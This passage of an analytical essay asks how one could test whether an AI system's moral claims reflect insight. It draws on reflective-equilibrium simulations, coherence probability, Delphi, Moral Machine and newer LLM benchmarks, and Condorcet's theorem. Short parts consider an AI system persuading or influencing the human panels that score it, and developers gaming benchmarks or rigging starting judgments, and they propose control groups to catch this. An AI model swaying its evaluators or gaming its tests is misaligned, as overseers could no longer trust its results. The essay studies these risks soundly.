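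Critics have called reflective equilibrium too conservative, and defenders have denied it. Beisbart and colleagues point out that the answer depends on how much weight faithfulness gets, a weight that the method's supporters have never specified.

### Where different starting points lead

If careful people always arrived at the same coherent position, that would be some reason to trust it. Later simulations with the same model tested this from 26,000 randomly generated starting points, two for each network of sentences. About half, 13,621, led to at least one full equilibrium, a position that has the best possible score and in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. Of those 13,621 starting points, 10,440 led to only one.

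Agreement between two agents was much less common. In 2,444 networks, each of the two starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two equilibria were the same in only 648 of these networks (27%). The process did bring agents closer together. Only 7% of the pairs of starting commitments were consistent with each other, compared with 31% of the pairs of final positions.

Another set of runs started from every possible point in 30 networks of seven sentences. In a typical network, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria. Coherence therefore rules out a great deal. Yet in all 30 networks, every sentence was accepted in at least one full equilibrium and rejected in another, so someone could defend either side of a question from a fully coherent position.

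*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models people who consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. Each agent's rule consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When the rule conflicts with an intuition, the agent can change the central case or the limit, ignore the intuition, or postpone the decision. Groups of ten agents who had little in common reached, on average, close to ten different equilibria. Agents who started with the same rule could also diverge, because one changed the rule where another ignored the intuition, and each choice affected later ones. Having more intuitions generally made them diverge more.

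The groups came close to agreement only when they shared much more than a rule, including the order in which they considered the cases and their usual way of resolving conflicts. Agents can't discuss their views in either model, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect discussion would help. The simulations also use sentences and cases without moral content, so they can't show how often real people would diverge. They do show that applying the method perfectly doesn't guarantee agreement.

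### Coherent fictions

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that the method gives no reason to think its starting points are credible. People can believe a moral judgment more or less strongly than it deserves, so a set of firmly held judgments can be coherent and still be false.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) imagined a man who judges that killing people at random is morally required. He is calm, well informed and confident, and he has nothing to gain, so his view meets the usual conditions for a considered judgment. He follows the method of reflective equilibrium flawlessly and ends with a coherent position that still includes random killing. Kelly and McGrath concluded that people should start only from judgments they are justified in holding. That would exclude the man's judgment, but people would need a way to tell which moral judgments are justified before they begin.

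Defenders reply that the objection overlooks how much the wide version requires. The man must face every serious argument against random killing and square his view with everything else he believes, and few people could do this without changing their minds. If he still doesn't, they compare him to a scientist so committed to creationism that no experiment could move him. In both cases, the fault may lie with the person rather than the method. T. M. Scanlon adds that a person can search conscientiously for equilibrium and still not be justified in accepting the principles that result.

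Scanlon's reply defends the method but makes equilibrium weaker evidence of justification. If someone can reach equilibrium without being justified, reaching it cannot establish that an AI system's moral claims are justified.

Baumberger and Brun offer a more helpful reply in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*. They argue that reflective equilibrium requires a coherent position in which enough of the commitments also have some credibility of their own. The random killer's position would then fail because its starting points had no such credibility. Baumberger and Brun thus answer Brandt in principle but concede much of his point, because this credibility has to come from somewhere other than coherence. McPherson, in *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* (2015), doubts that the method can explain where the credibility comes from. He thinks it describes people's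 moral sensibilities and leaves open how, or whether, they have moral knowledge.

### When agreement raises the probability of truth

Probability theory can show exactly how much initial credibility matters. In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis considered several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report is weak evidence on its own, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if all the witnesses had invented the same falsehood, so their agreement makes the story more credible. Laurence BonJour later argued that this holds even if the individual reports have no credibility at all. Lewis had held that the reports need some credibility of their own, and on the standard definitions he was right.

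Take a moral claim that is as likely to be true as false before anyone judges it. Two judgments each have a probability r of being correct, whether the claim is true or false, and any errors are independent. If both judgments favor the claim, the probability that it is true is

r² / (r² + (1 − r)²).

At r = 0.6, this is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. If the second judgment is copied from the first, the probability stays at r.

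| Reliability of each judgment | Two independent judgments agree | Second judgment copied from the first |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% | 60% |
| 80% | 94% | 80% |

If two judgments are each right only half the time, their agreement is no evidence that the claim is true. If they are right less often than that, perhaps because a shared culture has biased both, agreement makes the claim *less* likely to be true. Partial copying makes agreement weaker evidence than it would be if the judgments were independent. If each judgment is 80% reliable, agreement makes the claim 94% likely to be true when the two are independent, but only 86% when the second is a copy of the first half the time.

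*Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out a general proof by Erik Olsson. Each independent report multiplies the odds of a claim by the chance of getting that report if the claim is true, divided by the chance if it is false. For a report with no credibility, the two chances are equal, so the odds stay the same however many such reports there are. Coherence can therefore only increase credibility that already exists. Michael Huemer, who gave an early version of this argument, later rejected its definitions of independence and of lacking credibility. He showed that under other definitions coherence can help, though not that it must.

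Even with credible sources, a more coherent set of claims isn't always more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence ranks every pair of sets correctly, even when the sources are equally reliable and the sets start out equally probable. Olsson proved a similar result for witnesses who may or may not be reliable.

No score based only on how the claims in a set relate to one another can always rank sets correctly by how likely they are to be true. For example, two sets of three claims might each have a 10% chance of being entirely true. In the first set, the only other possibility is that exactly one claim is true. In the second, there is a 20% chance that exactly two are true and a 70% chance that none is. An independent source then affirms each claim. If sources are twice as likely to affirm a true claim as a false one, the first set has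 a 31% chance of being entirely true and the second has a 35% chance. If they are ten times as likely, the figures are 92% and 83%. The change in the sources' reliability reverses the order, although the claims and their relations to one another stay the same.

Reflective equilibrium can also make moral judgments less independent of the principles they are meant to support. If someone changes her judgment about the footbridge case to match her principle, that judgment no longer provides separate support for the principle, and she has partly created the fit she ends up with. A simple principle's fit with her judgments before she adjusted them is better evidence, especially its fit with judgments she hadn't considered when she chose it.

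Norman Daniels saw a related danger in wide equilibrium, where a background theory may rest on the same judgments as the principle it is supposed to support. He therefore required that the theory have some support independent of those judgments.

### How reliable the starting judgments are

Nobody can measure r for disputed moral judgments, since that would require knowing the correct answers. But psychologists can test whether judgments change with things that shouldn't matter. If reversing the order of two cases flips a yes-or-no verdict 20% of the time, one verdict in each flipped pair must be wrong, so average reliability across the two orders is at most 90%. Like other consistency checks, these experiments can only lower the upper limit on reliability.

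*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of these experiments, finds that order probably does affect moral judgments, although the published studies show some sign of bias toward positive results. Judgments about difficult cases are more susceptible than those about clear ones, and people seem more willing to make a later judgment stricter than more lenient. Expertise may not help much. In a 2015 experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, order and wording affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effects.

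The review concludes that the evidence doesn't support a more famous finding, in which psychologists reported that people judged others more harshly after smelling something foul or watching a disgusting film clip. It finds that several direct replications failed and that the pattern of published results suggests severe publication bias.

People's moral judgments are therefore somewhat unstable, particularly on hard questions, but the experiments don't show that these judgments are no better than chance. Brandt and his critics disagree about whether they are better than chance, and experiments on order or smell can't settle that.

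### Starting from human text

An AI system trained on human writing takes its starting judgments from people. If those judgments are credible, the system's may be too. But its verdicts on a thousand cases are not independent, since many may reflect the same common opinions. The system has also learned its principles from people, including philosophers who had already adjusted those principles to fit common judgments. When its principles and verdicts cohere, it may just be reproducing coherence that its sources had already achieved. If most of the text it learned from shares a mistake, the mistake will probably fit the rest of that text better than the correct view does.

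Still, a system that can compare far more cases than any philosopher might find a conflict that people have overlooked. Human writing contains both the principle that suffering matters no matter who feels it and a casual acceptance of how farms treat pigs. A system could show that the principle explains hundreds of other moral judgments, while the acceptance explains almost none. That would be a real argument for changing how people treat pigs, provided those other judgments deserve some trust. A system that gave more weight to faithfulness might instead restrict the principle to humans and score just as well.

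*The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* warns against expecting universal moral agreement and suggests that people who train AI systems use the method to give each system a more coherent version of its trainer's own morality. This seems achievable, but the system would also reproduce the trainer's moral mistakes.

### Coherence compared with a win

Coherence can do more than a consistency check to vindicate a claim that experts reject. It can give them a reason to abandon a particular belief, if the claim follows from principles that they hold more firmly and that explain much else they believe. This works only for people who share enough of those beliefs, whereas AlphaGo's win refuted any Go player who thought its move was a mistake, whatever else he believed about Go.

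The starting points are opinions, and faithfulness ties the result to them, so the signal isn't independent of opinion the way a win is. This matters less to a constructivist, for whom reaching equilibrium is closer to winning.

The formal model produces a definite verdict except in ties, and a computer can run it thousands of times. This depends on keeping the pool of sentences small, because an agent can accept, reject or ignore each one. Seven sentences give 3⁷ = 2,187 positions, and a hundred give more than 10⁴⁷. There is no agreed list of sentences or set of weights outside the model.

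That freedom also makes the signal easy to manipulate. A developer who wants a system to endorse some conclusion can choose starting judgments, weights or a pool of sentences that favor it. Publishing these choices before running the process would make manipulation harder, but someone would still have to defend them on moral grounds.

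## Predicting people's considered judgments on new cases

People's judgments test a moral principle better when no one has already adjusted them to fit it. Researchers can therefore develop a moral theory or an AI system using some cases, then test how well it predicts people's judgments about new cases.

### Rawls's decision procedure

John Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, looked for a reasonable method of settling conflicts between people's interests. He began by defining a *competent judge* as someone who has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, listens to reasons, watches for her own prejudices, and can imagine how things look to everyone involved. Rawls didn't require competent judges to accept any particular principle, because he wanted to count it in a principle's favor that they seem to follow it. That would be circular if they had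 to follow the principle to count as competent.

He also restricted which of their judgments to use. A judge had to have adequate information and nothing to fear or gain, be deciding a real conflict, feel certain of her verdict, and reach it without consciously applying an ethical principle. Other competent judges also had to agree about similar cases. For example, if a third of them decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest don't know, none of those judgments counts.

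Rawls then looked for a short list of principles that anyone could apply to the same cases to reach the same verdicts. The list had to be short because a separate principle for every case would reproduce the verdicts without explaining them. He also wanted the principles to settle new and difficult cases in a way that nearly all competent judges would accept after discussion. He compared this to a scientific theory's ability to predict facts that nobody yet knows.

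In present-day terms, this is a test on *held-out cases*, which the tester keeps back while building a theory or model and uses afterwards to score it:

accuracy = (held-out cases where the prediction matches people's judgment) / (all held-out cases).

The score requires no correct answers, only judgments, and people can supply those in large numbers.

### Self-driving cars and a short list of principles

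In the Moral Machine, an online game, players choose whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Players in more than 200 countries made about forty million decisions. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used the 12.5 million in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. It fitted models to 80% of these decisions and predicted the other 20%.

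Their simpler models give each character a value and add up the values on each side to get v_left and v_right. The predicted chance that a player saves the left side is

P(left) = exp(v_left) / (exp(v_left) + exp(v_right)).

If the two sides have equal value, the chance is 50%, and if the left side is ahead by 1, it is 73%.

| Model | What it takes into account | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
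| Equal weight | The number of characters | 57.1% |
| Animals and people | One value for all humans, another for all animals | 63.0% |
| Separate values | A value for each of 20 kinds of character | 73.2% |
| Expanded | Also whether the car must swerve and who is crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| Expanded, with contrasts | Also whether the dilemma sets, for example, old against young | 77.1% |
| Neural network | Any pattern in the inputs to the expanded model | 77.4% |

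The researchers found the added contrasts by looking for dilemmas where the neural network predicted much more accurately than the expanded model. In one, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally and a cat is crossing legally. The expanded model predicted that 41% of players would save the woman, but 78% did. It had learned a heavy penalty for jaywalking and applied it even when the alternative was saving a cat. After the researchers added six such contrasts, the simple model was almost as accurate as the network.

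No model could reach 100% accuracy, because players disagree. If 90% of them save the left side in one dilemma and 60% do in another, a model that predicts the majority choice in both will be right only 75% of the time on average.

Agrawal and colleagues came close to what Rawls wanted, a few readable principles that predict a great many verdicts. But the six contrasts include men against women, fit against fat, and high against low social status. A feature can help predict whom players save without being a good reason to save anyone. Rawls also wouldn't have counted these decisions as considered judgments, because every dilemma is hypothetical.

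### Delphi

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a system modeled on Rawls's procedure and trained on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

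On held-out situations, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, an OpenAI model without this training. Delphi still reached 86.9% when trained on only 0.1% of the training examples.

The researchers also asked Delphi whether 213 groups of people have each of 38 human rights. It denied the right in 1.3% of cases, most often to people who were poor or homeless or who came from places such as North Korea. The rate fell to 0.2% when they asked whether the group *should* have the right, so some of the denials may have described the world as it is. Jiang and colleagues counted every denial as an error because they assumed that all people have all these rights. That assumption is safe, but it's a moral premise that doesn't come from the prediction test. If a crowdworker had denied the same right, Delphi's denial would have been scored as a correct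 prediction.

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of some people's morality and don't endorse all of its verdicts.

### Where newer models miss

General-purpose models have since caught up with people on simple cases. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short cases to human annotators and to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Each model matched the majority of the annotators on 88% or 89% of the cases, while the annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the models, because matching a majority is easier than matching one person.

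High overall correlations with people's judgments can hide odd errors. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 between people's moral ratings and those of three open models. Yet some open models rated an action as morally worse when its description had more grammatical mistakes, while the mistakes did not affect people's ratings. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), models predicted people's decisions about reporting someone with rank correlations above 0.9 overall. On dilemmas about care, however, the correlation was about −0.54, meaning the predictions tended to go in the opposite direction from people's decisions.

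Familiar wording may explain some of the success. GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 published scenarios had correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed a word or two in 30 of those scenarios so that the text looked similar but had a different meaning. On a scale from about −4 to +4, people rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94 and cutting it off "to shave him" at +0.48. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated them −3.90 and −3.82. It also rated closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito almost as harshly as closing it on an elderly neighbor. The sentences are strange and the model is old, but a held-out case that closely resembles the training data is a poor test of what a system will predict about something new.

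Predictions are also worse where people disagree. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, with about 32 human verdicts on each, and rewrote the posts to make them harder for models to recognize. They then compared the share of people who found the behavior acceptable with how often a model called it acceptable when asked repeatedly. Even for the best method, which pooled the models' answers, the two shares differed by 22 percentage points on average. The gap was small when nearly everyone agreed, but grew to about 30 points when people were almost evenly split, where the largest possible gap is about 50. The models often repeated a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

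Rawls's stability rule would also exclude these cases, since competent people who disagree haven't produced a considered judgment. That leaves the cases on which most people already agree. A system that challenges the consensus there will lose points, and it cannot gain any on the excluded cases.

### Matching verdicts and reasoning well

Most research on the moral competence of language models has used some version of this score. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, which might come from crowdworkers or experts. Only ten checked whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched the reference answer.

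Snoswell and colleagues think there is no ground truth for such papers to use outside extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. Combining many opinions into one answer key can also make the key inconsistent. Suppose three people consider whether Ana must drive a friend to the airport. Two think she promised to, and two think such a promise would bind her, but only one thinks both. Majorities therefore think that she promised and that such a promise would bind her, yet two of the three conclude that she has no duty to drive. A system that predicts the majority perfectly on all three questions will fail a consistency check.

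Their alternative is to ask of an AI system what people ask of one another: verdicts within a reasonable range, adequate reasons, consistency, and understandable mistakes. This avoids penalizing a system for every unpopular answer. But someone has to decide where the reasonable range ends, and people once considered abolishing slavery unreasonable.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, use an analogy with mathematics to distinguish predicting people's judgments from reasoning well. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would not count as good at mathematics, because it would reproduce their errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

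They also compared written moral reasoning by six models from 2024 and early 2025 with reasoning by people. On 12 vignettes from published research, human raters judged every model at least as good as the people, and four better at picking out what mattered morally. The researchers then wrote 12 new vignettes with less loaded language and with the important facts mixed in among irrelevant ones. On these, three of the six models did worse than the people at picking out what mattered, and none did better. The comparison favored the people, because the researchers chose the best human answer for each vignette. Raters' preferences are also opinions, and an answer's style may have influenced them. Still, the drop suggests that models succeed on tidy vignettes partly because the writers have already singled out what matters.

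A model can reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. Machidon and colleagues had models and annotators choose the moral principles behind their verdicts. On everyday cases, two annotators shared an average of 42% of the principles that either had chosen, while a model and an annotator shared 35%. The difference is modest, and people's own reasons varied a good deal. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) similarly reports that five models judged whistleblowing much as people did but attributed different motives.

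A system's reasons matter because they affect what it will do in untested situations. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, its philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind argue in *Nature* that proof of moral competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will behave reliably at scale. They also argue that current tests don't provide this proof.

### Why an insight scores as an error

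Suppose people's present judgments are correct in 90% of a set of yes-or-no cases. A system that is right about every case will match people in 90% of them. So will a system that copies people but gives the opposite answer in a random 10% of cases. The copier is right in only 82% of cases: the 81% where people are right and it copies them, and the 1% where they are wrong and it gives the opposite answer. Nobody knows the real figure for people's accuracy, but at any figure below 100%, a perfect system and an imperfect copier can get the same score.

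A system that perfectly copies people's judgments scores 100% and beats a system that is always right, which loses points only where it has a moral insight that people lack. If developers train a model to raise this score, they will remove its insights along with its mistakes.

More judges won't fix this, because a larger sample only gives a more precise measurement of present opinion.

### Predicting what people will judge later

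Rawls had already seen that a good principle might conflict with some considered judgments. In his example, people blame others for traits those others couldn't have avoided. When shown that this conflicts with the rule against blaming people for what they can't help, they often withdraw the blame and keep the rule. Rawls counted it in a principle's favor if people kept the principle and gave up the conflicting judgment. He also hoped to explain the discarded judgment, for example by a factual mistake or a narrow bias.

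A tester could repair the held-out test by asking the system to predict the judgments people will make after they have had time to reflect, then scoring it against those judgments. A claim that people reject today could then count as a successful prediction if they accept it after reflection.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to predict slow judgments, though not moral ones. In one task, people gave the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, for example that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, and they could search the web. Each person answered after 15 or 30 seconds, could revise the answer after another minute or so, and revised it again at the end. They could spend at most just over four minutes on a comparison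 and eight minutes on a statement. More than 800 people supplied about 25,000 judgments.

The researchers scored predictions of the slow judgments by mean squared error, where lower is better. Always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.138 for quantities and 0.137 for statements. The best algorithm's errors were 0.098 and 0.123, which are 29% and 10% lower. When the researchers hid 97% of the slow judgments during training, to test how well fast judgments could replace them, the same algorithm's errors were 0.114 and 0.127.

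They judged their dataset a poor testing ground for three reasons. People's slow judgments were too close to their fast ones, leaving little change to predict. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise. And with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms couldn't learn much from the questions themselves. The best algorithm used only other people's answers to the same question, ignoring the question's content and the person's identity. A test of moral insight requires predictions about questions that no one has yet judged, which this algorithm could not have made.

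Language models can now read the questions, which solves part of the last problem. The data are still slow to collect, however. People can check a politician's claim in eight minutes, but they may need months to reconsider what they owe to animals or strangers.

In this study, the truth was a bad guide to what people would say after thinking, which is a warning for ethics. An algorithm that was given all the true answers, and predicted that everyone would give them with full confidence, had an error of 0.216 for quantities and 0.242 for statements. That was much worse than always predicting 50%, because people remained unsure or mistaken even after thinking. Evans and colleagues could at least confirm that slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones on average, but nobody can check that for moral judgments.

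### An example with 200 cases

Suppose an AI system proposes that distance in itself makes no difference to what people owe one another. The familiar principle is that people owe less to those who are far away. A panel gives yes-or-no verdicts on 200 cases about who must help whom. The familiar principle matches 190 of these first judgments, and the new one matches 184.

The panel then spends several weeks reading and thinking, judges the cases again, and reverses 14 of its verdicts. The familiar principle had matched all 14 original verdicts, so it loses 14 points. The new principle had matched 2 and missed 12, so it loses 2 points and gains 12.

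| Principle | First judgments matched | Judgments after reflection matched |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 190 (95%) | 176 (88%) |
| New | 184 (92%) | 194 (97%) |

Reflection reversed 12 of the 16 first judgments that the new principle had missed. If reflection had reversed 14 of the 200 verdicts at random, only about one of those 16 would have changed. The familiar principle's drop in score is weaker evidence, because that principle had matched so many first judgments that random reversals would have lowered its score by about 13 points.

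Suppose also that the two principles never missed the same first judgment, so that they disagree on 26 cases. Before reflection, the familiar principle led by 16 to 10. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a margin at least that large would occur about one time in three. After reflection, the new principle leads by 22 to 4, and a margin at least that large would occur about once in 1,900 tries. Related cases tend to change together, so the real odds are less extreme. Even so, this is the pattern to expect from a moral insight that people reject at first and accept after thinking it over.

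### Telling reflection from persuasion

A system that was merely persuasive could also produce this pattern. Suppose the panel spent those weeks talking to the AI system, which argued for its own principle. The 12 reversals could then show only that the system argues well. This is a practical danger, since Schröder and colleagues describe earlier research in which people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above an expert ethicist's.

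Another reason to distrust the result comes from Rawls, who excluded judgments that people reach by consciously applying a principle, because such judgments can't fairly test that principle. If the system teaches the panel its principle and the panel applies it, the 194 matches mostly show that the panel learned the principle. New cases won't reveal this problem, because the panel will apply the principle to those too.

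To separate the effects of reflection from those of persuasion, testers should record the predictions before anyone reflects, then randomly divide similar people into four groups. The first gets time to think and a neutral file of facts, but no arguments from the system. The second talks to the system as it argues for the new principle, the third talks to an equally capable system arguing for the familiar principle, and the fourth hears both. If roughly 12 of the 16 disputed verdicts change in every group, the system's advocacy can't be the cause. If 12 change among people who heard only the case for the new principle, but only one or two change in each other group, persuasion is the more likely explanation.

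Results in between are harder to interpret. A real insight may depend on an argument people wouldn't have found alone, so a lack of change in the unaided group doesn't prove manipulation. The group that heard both sides is more informative in that case. Testers can also have the system argue for a decoy, a principle they chose because it is bad. If the decoy changes as many minds as the system's own proposal, the reversals don't depend on a principle's merits. Testers could check whether the change lasts by collecting judgments again six months later, with no access to the system in between.

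These controls can show that people changed their minds for reasons other than the system's skill, but not that they changed them for the better.

### When correctness depends on reflection

Constructivists and ideal-observer theorists might answer that no further proof is needed, because they define correctness by what ideal reflection or an ideal observer would endorse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* traces the idea of an impartial standpoint to David Hume, who used it to explain why people's moral judgments agree. Later philosophers used such standpoints to justify principles. If they were right, counting verdicts after reflection is like counting the board at the end of a game of Go. The new principle then won by 194 to 176, and people's initial dislike of it doesn't matter.

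One reply is that the panel's reflection wasn't ideal. The rules of Go determine when a game ends, but no rule determines when people have reflected enough. After another year, the panel might reverse 20 more verdicts, which could put the familiar principle ahead again. Rawls admitted that his tests for a competent judge were vague, and making them precise requires moral choices, such as how much sympathy a judge should have and for whom. Different panels might also settle on different answers, as agents often did in the simulations of reflective equilibrium.

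A constructivist can point out that Go players face a similar difficulty. No one can compute perfect play, so they learn about the best move from games between imperfect players. Testers could similarly question the panel after a week, a month and a year. If the number of reversals fell from 14 to 5 to 1, and separate panels reached the same judgments, that would be good evidence of what people would judge after ideal reflection.

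But this defends reflection only as a way to estimate the best move. The final score of a game does more, because it determines who won, however badly both sides played. Matching people's judgments after a year of imperfect reflection doesn't make a principle correct, even on constructivist views that define correctness by ideal reflection.

### Prediction compared with a win

The original test, predicting people's present judgments, is easy to repeat, as the 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions show, but it can never vindicate a claim that the judges reject. Predicting their judgments after reflection can vindicate a claim they initially rejected, but each trial takes a panel weeks or months, so nobody can run ten thousand of them to average out luck.

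Both versions depend on opinion, but the repaired one does not depend on *present* opinion. This is a real improvement, because the experts' first reaction no longer decides the outcome. Both produce a definite score once the testers have chosen the cases, the judges and, in the repaired version, the length of reflection. Those choices can change who wins. In the example, the test would have shown no difference between the two principles if everyone in each case had lived in the same town.

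A developer can game the original test by training a system on the benchmark's cases, or on others very like them. Using new, secret cases helps prevent this, but the test can still be gamed more subtly, because a system that predicts people's judgments may also be able to influence them. Control groups can guard against this influence in an experiment that lasts a few weeks. They will be hard to find if the prediction concerns public opinion in ten years and most of the public has been asking the same system for advice.

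## Agreement among independent reasoners

If everyone on a panel has taken advice from the same AI system, their agreement with it is weak evidence that it is right. Agreement among reasoners who have had no contact is stronger evidence. Like the independent witnesses in C. I. Lewis's argument, they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, so if each is at least somewhat reliable, their shared conclusion is probably correct.

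This inference works for moral claims if the reasoners started with different views and if nothing except the claim's correctness is likely to have led them to agree.

### Parfit's mountain

Derek Parfit, a moral realist, applied the argument to moral theories in *On What Matters* (2011). *In Search of the Trinity* (Baumann 2021) sets out his reasoning. Parfit looked for the best versions of Kantianism, consequentialism and contractualism, which philosophers usually treat as rivals. In these versions, Kantians follow the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws, and consequentialists follow the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best. Parfit argued that these are the same principles, because everyone has impartial reasons to want things to go best and no other reasons outweigh them. He added that they are very probably also the only principles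 that no one could reasonably reject, which are the ones contractualists follow. He concluded that the three groups "are climbing the same mountain on different sides". According to *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles* (McNaughton and Rawling), he regarded the convergence as encouraging evidence that he was on the right track.

The agreement between Parfit's three theories is more encouraging the further apart they started. Parfit wanted the strongest version of each theory, which need not be the version its founders held. T. M. Scanlon objected that in one sense none of the three is Kantian, because Parfit explains what people can rationally will by what they have reason to do, while Kant explained what people have reason to do by what they can rationally will. Parfit also revised all three theories himself, and if the same judgments about cases guided each revision, the agreement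 partly reflects those judgments.

*Are We climbing the same mountain?* argues that the theories could agree about which acts are wrong, though this is unlikely, but that it is conceptually impossible for them to agree about why. Parfit also proposed a "Triple Theory", on which an act is wrong just when a principle that passes all three tests forbids it. Baumann thinks this leaves Parfit with a dilemma. If three theories remain, nobody can tell which one gives the right explanation, and that invites a new kind of skepticism. If the Triple Theory replaces them, Parfit has given up on reconciling the three traditions, and he has also lost his evidence, because a single theory has no other theory to agree with.

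### Disagreement that lasts

Parfit wanted convergence because its absence alarmed him. He thought that a person can't rationally keep a belief if equally reliable and well-informed people disagree with her and she has no reason to think she is more likely to be right.

Sextus Empiricus, an ancient skeptic quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, inferred from moral disagreement that nothing is good or bad by nature. Sarah McGrath concludes more modestly that people's beliefs about hotly contested moral questions don't amount to knowledge. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) explains her reasoning. The public also argues about evolution and global warming, but on those questions people can identify experts, and the experts largely agree. Ethics has no independent check on who is getting things right, and long study has not brought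 philosophers to a common view. Someone with a contested moral belief therefore has no more reason to suspect error in her opponents than in herself.

Sherman replies that treating everyone as equally reliable has strange results. He was inclined to think human cloning is not inherently wrong, but a 2014 Gallup poll found that a large majority of Americans disagreed. On that assumption, he would have had to become highly confident of a view he doubted. If the count includes everyone who has ever lived, the majority might even favor slavery.

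McGrath had already conceded that abolitionists had good reason to distrust their opponents, many of whom had money in the slave trade. Nobody could check directly whether money was distorting these opponents' moral judgment, but money distorts judgment about other things. Sherman builds a general rule from such cases. A person may claim an advantage over her opponents if most people who have considered it agree that it is an advantage, if her opponents would probably have to admit this on reflection, and if she can explain why they haven't noticed that they lack it. Willingness to consider that one might be wrong meets all three conditions. Sherman thinks that most people without such handicaps favor same-sex marriage and equality between men and women, though he offers this as a plausible impression, without a survey to prove it.

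His rule improves on a simple headcount by leaving out people with recognizable faults. But the people who remain may have gone to similar universities and read the same books, so they may still share a mistake.

### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how the reliability of a majority depends on the size of a group. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each of *n* reasoners is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. For an odd *n*, the chance that the majority is right is

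P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k reasoners are right. If *p* is above one half, this chance rises toward certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, it falls toward zero.

| Each reasoner is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% |
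| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% |

The theorem assumes that one answer is correct before anyone votes. This assumption doesn't require moral realism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes. A constructivist can also use the theorem, as long as whatever makes the answer correct is in place before the vote. An error theorist can't, because she thinks no answer is correct.

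The other assumption, independence, is much harder to satisfy. Voters who never meet can still share evidence, language and habits of thought, which make their errors coincide. Suppose the evidence that people share points the right way on 80% of questions, and each person is right 70% of the time on those questions. On the other 20%, the evidence misleads them, and each person is right only 30% of the time. One person is then right 62% of the time, and a majority of eleven is right 75% of the time. A majority of a million is right about 80% of the time, and no larger group can do better, because it will still be wrong whenever the shared evidence misleads.

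Consulting more people lowers the chance of a correct answer on the misleading questions, from 30% with one person to 8% with eleven. A moral insight corrects something that most people believe, so it probably concerns one of these questions.

### How many reasoners a group is worth

Statisticians summarize the effect of shared errors with the *effective number of reasoners*, which is how many fully independent reasoners would carry as much evidence as the group. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two members,

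effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The group counts as *n* reasoners when *r* = 0 and as one when *r* = 1. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so at *r* = 0.7 even a very large group counts as fewer than 1.5 reasoners.

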